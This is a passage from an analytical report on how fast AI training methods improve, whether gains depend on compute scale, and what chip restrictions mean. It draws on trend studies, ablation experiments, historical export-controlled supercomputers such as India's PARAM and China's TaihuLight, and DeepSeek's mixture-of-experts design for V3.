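The line-fitting method can also exaggerate the fall in compute if the first model to reach a level used far more than it needed. The commenter suspected that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had driven Scher's result this way. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the objection and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up. But the data omit OpenAI's o1 because its compute is unknown, and Scher concedes that o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, which would have made that line less steep. Ho gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, a pace that would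 reduce compute needs 244-million-fold in a year.

Statistical formulas don't depend on a few record-setters, but they require stronger assumptions. Ho admits that one of his papers assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an MIT researcher, argued that this assumption could badly bias the result in either direction.

An invented example shows how differences between companies' methods can distort estimates of progress. Company A trains a model with 10^24 FLOP that scores 50, and company B trains one with 10^25 FLOP that scores 60. If their methods are equally good, ten times the compute adds 10 points. A year later, A scores 60 with the same 10^24 FLOP, so its methods seem to have improved tenfold. But if B's methods were worse than A's, and A would have scored 70 with B's compute, then ten times the compute adds 20 points, and A's 10-point gain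 represents only a 3.2-fold improvement. If B's methods were better than A's, the true improvement would be more than tenfold.

Whitfill estimates that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the figure in Ho's paper. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The objection is especially relevant here because Mertens and colleagues found that developers differ enormously in efficiency. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers and that outsiders have overestimated Claude's training compute. If the datasets include those overestimates, recent models look less efficient than they are, and the studies understate progress at the frontier.

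An average over many years may also be out of date. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Broader measures of capability have not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital. The loss figures also combine the effects of larger training runs and better methods, so they don't show how much of the change at OpenAI came from efficiency.

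### How much of the gain is better data

A tenfold yearly improvement is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and both are transformers with broadly similar designs. At tenfold a year, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, and Ho doubts that changes in architecture could explain a gain that large.

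The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain came from better data. Early developers trained on barely sorted web pages. Developers now filter the text heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and add synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue. Ho finds the argument persuasive but incomplete, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

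Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea by training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained combinations of the two, such as an old recipe on new text, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

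This is good evidence that data quality matters, but 10^19 FLOP is less than a hundred-thousandth of what a large modern training run uses. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality data. They also warn against dismissing the work on recipes, much of which went into making very large runs possible. A method that stops training from breaking down on a huge cluster may save no compute at 10^19 FLOP. Their experiment also left out synthetic data and post-training, which have produced many recent gains.

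If better data explains much of the trend, that is good news for a developer short of chips, who can download the same public text collections as everyone else and filter them with far less compute than a large training run takes. Synthetic data helps less, since someone has to run a strong model to write it. Testing which data works best also takes trial runs, though Patel and Han's experiment shows that small ones can be informative.

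### What an average rate does not reveal

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic's experience seems at first to show that chips matter less than they used to. Kaplan's claim reverses the 2024 finding that compute contributed most, but both could be right because they cover different periods and different kinds of training.

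But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The figure of 10^26 FLOP covers training a finished model but not the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train it. A competitor with just enough compute for the final run could repeat the result only if it already knew the method.

Compute and methods improved together throughout the period, a correlation that Ho and colleagues list among the limits of their 2024 study. Trend studies therefore can't show whether a developer short of compute could have produced the improvements they measure, because there is no record of how methods would have progressed with far fewer chips.

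Estimating what would happen in that world requires a theory of how research works. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. With the same researchers and a tenth of the experiment compute, a developer would progress at 35% of the leader's speed. If the field-wide rate were tenfold a year, the developer's own inventions would provide only about 2.3-fold, and the rest would have to come from copying. The exponents are assumptions, so the calculation is more an illustration of how large the error could be than a measurement of it.

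The studies also leave out one kind of progress that a restricted developer might be especially good at. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping chips busy as clusters grow takes a lot of engineering. This work lets a company get more FLOP from the same hardware, so the studies count it as extra compute rather than better methods. For example, software that works around slow links between chips would help a developer without changing its measured algorithmic efficiency.

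Scale-dependent improvements can bias estimates in the other direction, overstating the gain for a developer whose compute has not grown. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it had still used only 10^25 FLOP in 2026, the new methods might have matched what the old ones did with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of only 2.5-fold.

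Davidson thinks this bias is minor when a company compares models released a few months apart. It could be very large over a decade in which training runs grew a millionfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found in small training experiments that most of the measured gains did depend on scale.

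## Training experiments on which improvements need large compute

Trend studies are limited to the models companies have released. In an experiment, a researcher can train one model with an improvement and one without it, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Repeating the comparison with larger models shows whether the compute-equivalent gain changes with scale.

The weakness of these experiments is their small scale. They require many training runs, so researchers outside the big companies usually train models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones.

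### Compute-dependent and compute-independent improvements

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models would keep improving if computing power were frozen at its current level. They call an improvement compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute. Compute-dependent is their term for a scale-dependent improvement, which may even do some harm in small runs. They estimated the gains from well-known improvements, mostly using figures in the papers that introduced them:

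| Improvement | What it does | Gain in training | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates all the tokens in a text to each other at once | 20–50 | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Uses a small part of the network for each token | 7–11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some earlier tokens | 4.8–7 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | Stores less information about earlier tokens | about 1 | Dependent |
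| Rotary embeddings | Represent word order through relative positions | 1.7 | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.67 | Independent |
| FlashAttention | Moves data around the chip more efficiently | 1 | Independent |

The last column of numbers includes only savings in FLOP, so it leaves out other gains in speed. FlashAttention makes training two to four times faster without reducing the number of operations, and multi-query attention lets a model generate text about 12 times faster.

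The transformer estimate comes from English-to-French translation, where the best older model took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train and a transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less compute. The upper estimate for mixture of experts is much less reliable because it comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which differ in many other ways.

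All the large gains in the table are classed as compute-dependent, but the classification relies heavily on judgement. For example, Sanderson and colleagues put multi-query attention in that class mainly because large models benefit most from faster inference. The table is therefore suggestive evidence, not a measurement of how each gain changes with scale.

Some of the gains come from direct measurements on small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with each training run lasting 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

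| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The combined gain of 3.5 emphasised in the paper's abstract fell to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size. The supposedly compute-independent improvements were worth less in the larger model. The two compute-dependent ones moved in the predicted direction, from harmful to roughly neutral, but neither helped. Their results in the larger model also look inconsistent with the losses in the same table. Both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline there, which should mean a gain of at least 1 under the paper's definition.

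The experiment tested only two model sizes, too few to establish a trend, and did not run full training, which would have taken about 600,000 steps. Mixture of experts, the most relevant method for DeepSeek, was too demanding to test. The experiment shows that some improvements help on hardware that almost anyone can get. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls can slow progress but not stop it. This seems right, although their runs give little evidence of how large the slowdown would be.

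### The transformer's growing advantage

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team at MIT, covers a wider range of sizes. The team tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They first ran ablations on a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring the efficiency lost.

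Most components gave small gains. A newer activation function (the simple formula applied to numbers between layers) gave a gain of 1.17, rotary embeddings 1.44, a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) 1.67, and moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer 1.87.

The gains also overlapped. Four changes whose separate gains multiply to 3.55-fold gave only a 1.33-fold gain together. Moving from the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain instead of the predicted 21.7-fold. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Someone testing parts this way would overestimate each one's contribution. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raises the total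 to 76-fold, still about 290 times too small.

The team therefore looked for gains that grow with scale. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can process all the tokens in parallel. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, then fitted a curve to each:

- Transformer: loss = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093) + 1.9
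- LSTM: loss = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067) + 1.9

*C* is training compute. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.) On these curves, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

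A transformer with older components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The newer components shifted the scaling curve slightly but did not make it much steeper.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The second large scale-dependent gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 implied that a developer with 100 times more compute should make the model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more text. In 2022 Google DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, which here means about tenfold each. This change is called Chinchilla rebalancing, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

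Under the MIT team's formulas, the older advice for a budget of 10^22 FLOP leads to a model of 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. The newer advice leads to about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens for the same budget. A model trained according to the newer advice would match the first model's loss with 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, a 3.4-fold gain in compute efficiency.

| Compute used under the older advice | Compute needed for the same loss after rebalancing | Gain |
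|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 8.2 × 10^19 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^21 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5.6 × 10^22 | 18 |

The calculation assumes that developers followed the older advice, which is unclear for many models. The example is still helpful because the method is a formula that anyone can copy for free, but its value depends on how much compute the developer has.

For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the team extrapolates a 352-fold gain from the transformer and a 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing. All other changes contribute another factor of about 2.6, bringing the total gain to roughly 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the team uses logarithms to calculate each one's share. The transformer and rebalancing, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88% of the total.

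The estimated total gain has changed a lot between versions of the paper. The first version extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2025 and found a gain of over 20,000-fold. The ICML conference version gave 6,930-fold for 2023, about twice the latest figure. The share due to scale-dependent changes has stayed close to 90% in every version.

The MIT team probably underestimated this share by treating mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage of mixture of experts over a dense model, which uses its whole network for every token, grew with compute. For one efficient design, their fitted formula gives a gain of about 4.5 at 10^20 FLOP and just over 7 at 10^22. They tested the prediction with a model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion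 parameters for each token. After training on a trillion tokens, it matched a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model with less than a seventh of the compute. This is better evidence than the transformer extrapolation because the test run was thousands of times larger than the MIT team's.

### Progress at a fixed small size

The nanoGPT speedrun also shows how fast methods improve when models stay small. In this public contest, volunteers race to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight H100s. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the starting version took 45 minutes in early 2024. The record was down to 3 minutes by January 2025 and reached 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year.

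*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by Gundlach, the lead author of the MIT paper, uses the contest to estimate progress since GPT-2. Gundlach treats the starting version as typical of 2019 methods, so the roughly 30-fold gain is spread over seven years, or 1.6-fold a year with model size and data held fixed. Almost all the time saved came from doing fewer operations rather than doing them faster. Counting better data and better use of it might raise the rate to around 2.2-fold a year, though this estimate relies on the little information available about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

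These rates are lower than most estimates from trend studies, which fits the idea that growing training runs produced much of the measured progress. The contest gains varied little with scale. They were slightly larger in small models, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has warned that some of the tricks probably won't work in larger ones.

The contest also gives some reason to doubt the ablations, because it suggests a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while the MIT results imply only a 2.85-fold gain. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We run out of data in 2028-2031* objected similarly that much the same changes gave about a threefold gain in the MIT team's tiny transformer and a tenfold gain in the contest's larger model. Some improvements that look scale-independent may therefore grow with scale. Contestants may also have tuned their methods to this test, and Gundlach thinks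 the ablations probably missed some innovations.

### How a limit on compute limits known methods

If the largest gains appear only at scale, a developer with limited compute can know about a method and still get little from it. Rebalancing lets a developer match an old-style run of 10^24 FLOP with 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer with 10^23 FLOP gets the whole 18-fold saving. A developer limited to 10^21 FLOP can't do that run, and the best model it can train with the same published formula only matches one from an old-style run of about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a gain of a little over twofold.

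How much a chip restriction limits the use of known methods therefore depends on how tight it is. The rules of 2022 to 2024 left Chinese companies with far more compute than they needed to benefit from these methods. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, for instance, were easily enough to benefit from transformers, rebalancing and mixture of experts. The restrictions would be more damaging if the next major method helped only in training runs too large for Chinese companies to carry out.

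Because some gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress also varies with the baseline. Suppose a company trains mixture-of-experts transformers and increases its compute every year but invents nothing new. The MIT team calculates that the company's efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year compared with LSTMs. It wouldn't grow at all compared with dense transformers, assuming the twofold gain over them is constant.

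Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares efficiency gains under growing and fixed compute in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using numbers from the paper's first version. The gain was 21,400-fold when measured along the actual growth in training compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM. Forethought infers that a hard limit on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than earlier estimates implied. Chip restrictions are a much looser limit, but the same reasoning applies to some extent.

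New methods may also be harder to find with little compute. Multi-query and sparse attention looked harmful in the smallest runs by Sanderson and colleagues, and a researcher with only those results would probably have dropped them. Forethought expects good methods to be easy to spot at large scale, where even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM in 2026.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development. Davidson argues that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, replies that leading companies' "small" experiments use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a huge amount for an academic but well within reach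 of a company like DeepSeek, so the reply is stronger evidence that independent researchers are at a disadvantage than that a large Chinese company is.

### Reasons to doubt the extrapolation

The MIT team's LSTM experiments stop below roughly 10^17 FLOP, but their conclusions concern runs of 10^22 or more. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes the first version of the team's paper as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. If the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents is 25% smaller than measured, the total gain for 2023 is 485x, and if it is 25% larger, the gain is 35,860x, even when the curves are made to match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP.

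The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, while the MIT team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. However, the extrapolation predicts a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels, which is not far from the 60-fold estimate that Ho and colleagues reached from historical data, or the 20- to 50-fold estimate from the original translation results. The transformer's advantage at that scale is therefore fairly well supported, but the 352-fold figure for 2023 is much less certain.

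The experiments also leave out much of what has improved models recently. The MIT team didn't test better data, and it is unclear whether the gains from better data grow or shrink with scale. Forethought cites research suggesting that filtering training text helps small runs but eventually harms very large ones, which would favour a developer short of compute. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

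None of the experiments covers the reinforcement learning behind R1. There is some reason to expect its effectiveness to depend on scale, because a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. Small models also seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought would be surprised if there were no scale dependence, but says the evidence is inconclusive. If Forethought is right, a developer needs a strong base model for reasoning training to work well, and DeepSeek already had one in V3.

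Restricted developers can also copy improvements they could not have discovered themselves. DeepSeek didn't have to repeat the research that produced the transformer or DeepMind's scaling laws. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach modest benchmark scores fell by up to 8,000-fold between 2022 and 2025, far more than the small-scale experiments would suggest. Their figure includes gains from data and from individual developers' methods, so it doesn't directly contradict the experiments, but it suggests that progress below the frontier need not be slow.

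Fogelson and colleagues accept that frontier companies could keep their methods secret, which would make them harder to copy and slow others' progress. But they argue that their result for measures with an upper limit holds as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely, and that scale-dependent gains don't change this result.

The historical pattern may also reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the field found methods suited to large runs because companies expected their training runs to keep growing. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed budget. A developer facing a long-term chip shortage would have more reason to do so, and academic laboratories already do some work of this kind. The speedrun gives this idea modest support, since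 volunteers using eight accelerators found large savings once the rules fixed the size of the model. Several of their tricks may fail in bigger models, but that matters less to a developer without enough chips to train them.

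## Earlier cases of development under restricted hardware

The United States restricted exports of powerful computers long before it restricted AI chips. In 1949, the United States and its allies set up a committee to keep Western technology from strengthening the Soviet bloc's armed forces. Until the mid-1980s, American rules covered nearly every computer bound for a communist country. The United States also refused some computer exports to India and China, and both countries built their own supercomputers.

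Peak and sustained speed are often confused in claims about these machines. Peak speed is the number of operations a computer would do each second if every chip were always busy. Sustained speed is the number it does each second on a real program, when chips spend some time waiting for memory and for each other. Both are usually measured in megaflops (a million FLOP per second), gigaflops (a billion) or petaflops (10^15).

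### India's PARAM

In the 1980s India asked to buy a dual-processor X-MP supercomputer from the American company Cray Research to forecast the weather. The US government considered the X-MP too advanced to export to India, which settled for a less advanced model in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Security conditions then kept most Indian scientists from using it.

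In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it about $12 million to build a machine with a peak speed of one gigaflops within three years. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* names the delays over the Cray as a major motive, along with confidence in India's own engineers. C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in mid-1991, on time and on budget.

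A separate dispute concerned a $10 million Cray for the Indian Institute of Science. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), a Washington Post article, presents PARAM as India's answer to such licensing battles. But India did not give up on the purchase until December 1992, more than a year after the first PARAM was finished.

India could not manufacture a fast processor, so C-DAC built a machine from 256 slow ones. These were transputers, commercially available chips from the British company Inmos with built-in links to one another. Each had a claimed peak of 4.25 megaflops, which gives 1,088 megaflops for the whole machine. Patnaik reports that C-DAC imported only the chips and developed everything else itself, including over a million lines of code. The effort took more than 300 person-years.

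The PARAM 8000 sustained 100 to 200 megaflops on real programs, or 9–18% of its peak. In 1992 C-DAC decided that the machine's transputer processors were too weak and added Intel's i860, an American chip with a claimed peak of 60 megaflops. Sixteen i860s, each with four transputers to handle communication, sustained as much as the original 256 processors. The programming environment stayed the same, so nearly all of this improvement came from a better imported chip.

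Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy, though far less powerful than the best Crays. Halan (1993), in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, identifies this machine as the PARAM 8600, with a reported peak of 6 gigaflops, although people often repeat the 28-fold figure for its predecessor, the PARAM 8000. Dividing 6 gigaflops by 28 gives about 214 megaflops for the Cray, which suggests that the comparison used peak speeds for both machines. If so, it is a poor guide to which would have finished a weather forecast sooner. The Cray's technology was also 11 years old by then.

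PARAM was still an achievement. It cost about $350,000 and sold to customers in Canada, Britain, Germany and Russia. But India did not catch up with the fastest supercomputers. The PARAM 10000, which C-DAC unveiled in 1998, ran at 100 gigaflops. According to Down To Earth's *Giga-hit or mega-flop?*, American machines were about ten times as fast, and each PARAM installation needed customised software.

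### What analysts concluded about clusters and software

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, examined which computers the United States could still keep from countries such as Russia, China and India. It argued that every military application needs some minimum amount of computing power. This minimum falls as algorithms and software improve, while the computers that anyone can easily buy get faster. Once one of these computers meets the minimum, export controls can no longer prevent the application.

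This is an early version of the argument about catch-up progress, except that Goodman and colleagues expected most of the progress to come from hardware. They estimated that in mid-1995 governments could not control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second, and they expected that threshold to pass 16,000 million before 2000. They gave no comparable rate for algorithms. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up study, concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

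An obvious way around the controls was to connect many ordinary workstations into a cluster. But the network between workstations was 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside an integrated supercomputer. Goodman and colleagues found that clusters did well when each machine could work alone for a long time, as in image analysis, but poorly on weather prediction, where each part of the map constantly affects its neighbours. In most of the tests they reviewed, performance improved up to about 8 to 12 machines, and few programs ran much faster on larger clusters.

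Goodman and colleagues also doubted that software could substitute for better hardware. Engineers in restricted countries had once gained an advantage by combining many processors while Western manufacturers relied on single fast ones. Western workstation makers, which had better hardware, then adopted the same approach and benefited at least as much. Their multiprocessor machines became about a hundred times faster in three years. To keep up, engineers in restricted countries needed faster chips, more chips or better software. Goodman and colleagues judged getting faster chips "essentially impossible", getting more chips increasingly unlikely and improving software difficult, partly because Western companies were spending heavily on software too.

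Their judgement about software is informed opinion, because they had about three months for the study and said that hard data on how applications, algorithms and machines relate was inadequate and often nonexistent. The claims about the limits of clusters, however, are based on tests.

### China's supercomputers after April 2015

In April 2015 the Commerce Department blocked exports of high-end Intel processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres. China already had the world's fastest computer, Tianhe-2, which used Intel chips. Its builders at the National University of Defense Technology had planned to upgrade it with Intel's newest Xeon Phi, an accelerator for scientific work.

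Fourteen months later, a different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers, using 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. Its peak performance was 125 petaflops, and it reached 93 petaflops on Linpack, the benchmark that decides the ranking. In an interview with the supercomputing conference SC16 (2016), Jack Dongarra, an editor of the TOP500, said he expected the United States to have comparable machines in production only in about 2018.

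TaihuLight was probably not a response to the export ban, though many people saw it as one. Feldman (2016) wrote in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* that the ban probably did not affect the machine's schedule, because its builders had already planned to use the new Chinese chip. In 2011, they had installed an earlier machine with an older chip from the same family. TaihuLight therefore shows that China could build such a supercomputer without Intel chips, but not that it learned to do so in the fourteen months after the ban.

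The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is a better test because the ban did force a change of plan. Feldman thought that the Xeon Phi would probably have taken the machine past 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared in June 2016. The university instead developed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) reported in September 2017 that the upgraded system, with a planned peak of 94.97 petaflops, was not yet finished. The ban therefore seems to have delayed the project by more than a year without reducing its planned peak speed by much.

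These machines may also not have been entirely home-made. Dongarra told HPCwire that the Matrix-2000's designers claimed to have manufactured it in China but did not want to disclose the process. Feldman describes TaihuLight's internal network as Chinese, but Mellanox, a foreign supplier of network equipment, credits Dongarra with reporting its parts at the site in a press release published by insideHPC, *Mellanox Technology Accelerates the World’s Fastest Supercomputer* (2016). One of China's three next large projects relied on processor technology licensed from the American company AMD, according to The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer*.

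### TaihuLight on real programs

Linpack solves a huge set of linear equations and does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, so it favours machines with many fast processors. Like many scientific programs, the HPCG benchmark does little arithmetic per number fetched, so machines with slow memory score poorly on it. TaihuLight's chip could do 22.4 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, compared with 7.2 for the new Xeon Phi, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016). The later H20 had the opposite balance, with fast memory relative to its processing speed.

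| Machine | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight (China) | 93.0 | 0.37 | 0.4% |
| Tianhe-2 (China) | 33.9 | 0.58 | 1.7% |
| K computer (Japan) | 10.5 | 0.60 | 5.7% |

The TaihuLight scores are from June 2016, and the others are from TOP500 (2017). The K computer had about a ninth of TaihuLight's Linpack speed but scored higher on HPCG. The organisers of the HPCG list reported that by November 2017 TaihuLight was only about 20% slower than the fastest machine on that benchmark. That implies a score near 0.48, almost a third higher than in 2016. Its Linpack score had not changed, so better software is the most likely explanation. The gain is useful but small compared with the differences in the table.

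TaihuLight could also run large scientific programs. Dongarra reported that simulations of ocean waves and of materials sustained 30 to 40 petaflops, or 24–32% of peak. An atmospheric simulation ran at only about 1.5 petaflops, but it used an implicit method, which solves for all grid points together and can therefore take longer time steps. Such a program may finish sooner than one that does more operations per second, because it needs fewer operations in total.

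For AI, Linpack is probably the better guide to training and HPCG to inference, though AI training uses lower precision than Linpack.

### What replaced the missing hardware

| Machine | Hardware the builders could not get | What they used instead | Comparison with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM 8000 (1991) | Dual-processor Cray X-MP | 256 imported chips and new parallel software | Far slower than the best Crays |
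| TaihuLight (2016) | None that it had planned to use | Chinese processors | First on Linpack, behind on HPCG |
| Tianhe-2A (after 2015) | Intel Xeon Phi | Chinese accelerator | Similar planned peak, over a year late |

In all three cases, the restricted hardware was replaced mostly by other hardware. Software was essential, since 256 transputers would have been useless without it, but it mainly kept the processors busy rather than reducing the number of operations. The atmospheric simulation is the clearest example of an algorithm that may have reduced that number, but Dongarra's figures cover only its speed, not the operations it saved.

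These machines are therefore weak evidence that better algorithms can make up for missing chips, and stronger evidence that a determined government with enough time and money can find or build other chips. Doing so is harder for AI accelerators because Chinese chipmakers depend on foreign memory. But AI training has become several times more efficient each year, so algorithms could help a restricted AI developer much more than they helped the builders of PARAM.

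### Why successful cases overstate the odds

PARAM and TaihuLight are famous because they worked. Suppose 20 restricted programmes each have a one-in-ten chance of building a competitive machine. On average two succeed, and if only those two get international attention, a reader who looks up "supercomputers built under export controls" will find only successes. The same problem affects DeepSeek, which became known worldwide because R1 was good.

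The Soviet Union is a counterexample. Its engineers had been combining weak processors since the early 1960s to try to make up for poor domestic chips. They tried an unusually wide range of designs, but Goodman and colleagues found that they rarely produced usable machines. The Elbrus-2, the most powerful to enter series production, appeared in the mid-1980s with ten processors and a speed of 94 megaflops, compared with a peak of 160 megaflops for the American Cray-1 of 1976.

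Soviet engineers had the talent and several decades to use it, but they lacked a supply of good chips. C-DAC, by contrast, could buy transputers and later i860s. Russian institutes also began building with Western processors around 1990, when these became easier to get.

China's supercomputing record before TaihuLight is also less impressive, and a study that began with that machine would miss nearly four decades of slower progress. The university behind Tianhe-2 began work in 1978 on a computer similar to the Cray-1. It finished the first version in 1983, but a 400-megaflop successor did not pass its tests until 1992. At least a dozen other Chinese institutes had multiprocessor projects by 1995, few of them known outside the field.

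Export controls did not cause all of these disappointments. The collapse of the Soviet economy ended many projects, and computer companies with full access to American chips fail too. A fair estimate of the odds of success would need a list of every programme that began under restrictions, including the failures, and a similar list of unrestricted ones. The 1995 study comes closest, because it surveyed whole countries instead of starting with their best machines. It found that Western multiprocessor workstations, which were too common to control, had overtaken most if not all of the computers Russia, China and India had built for themselves.

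## How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on restricted chips

Unlike the builders of PARAM and TaihuLight, DeepSeek used model design and software to make up for its hardware's main weakness, the H800's slow links. It also used methods that required less arithmetic.

Nearly all the evidence comes from DeepSeek's own papers. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested some of their methods by ablation on two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. They did not train a full-size V3 with one method removed, so each method's effect on V3 itself has to be extrapolated from the smaller models.

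### Mixture of experts

In each layer of a transformer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. For each token, a component called the router scores the other 256 and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

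Mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic needed for training, which Zhao and colleagues put at 250 billion operations per token for V3, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which uses its whole network for every token. But the developer still has to store all 671 billion of V3's parameters, and tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts. The design therefore saves arithmetic, which the H800 already does quickly, but uses more link bandwidth, which the chip lacks.

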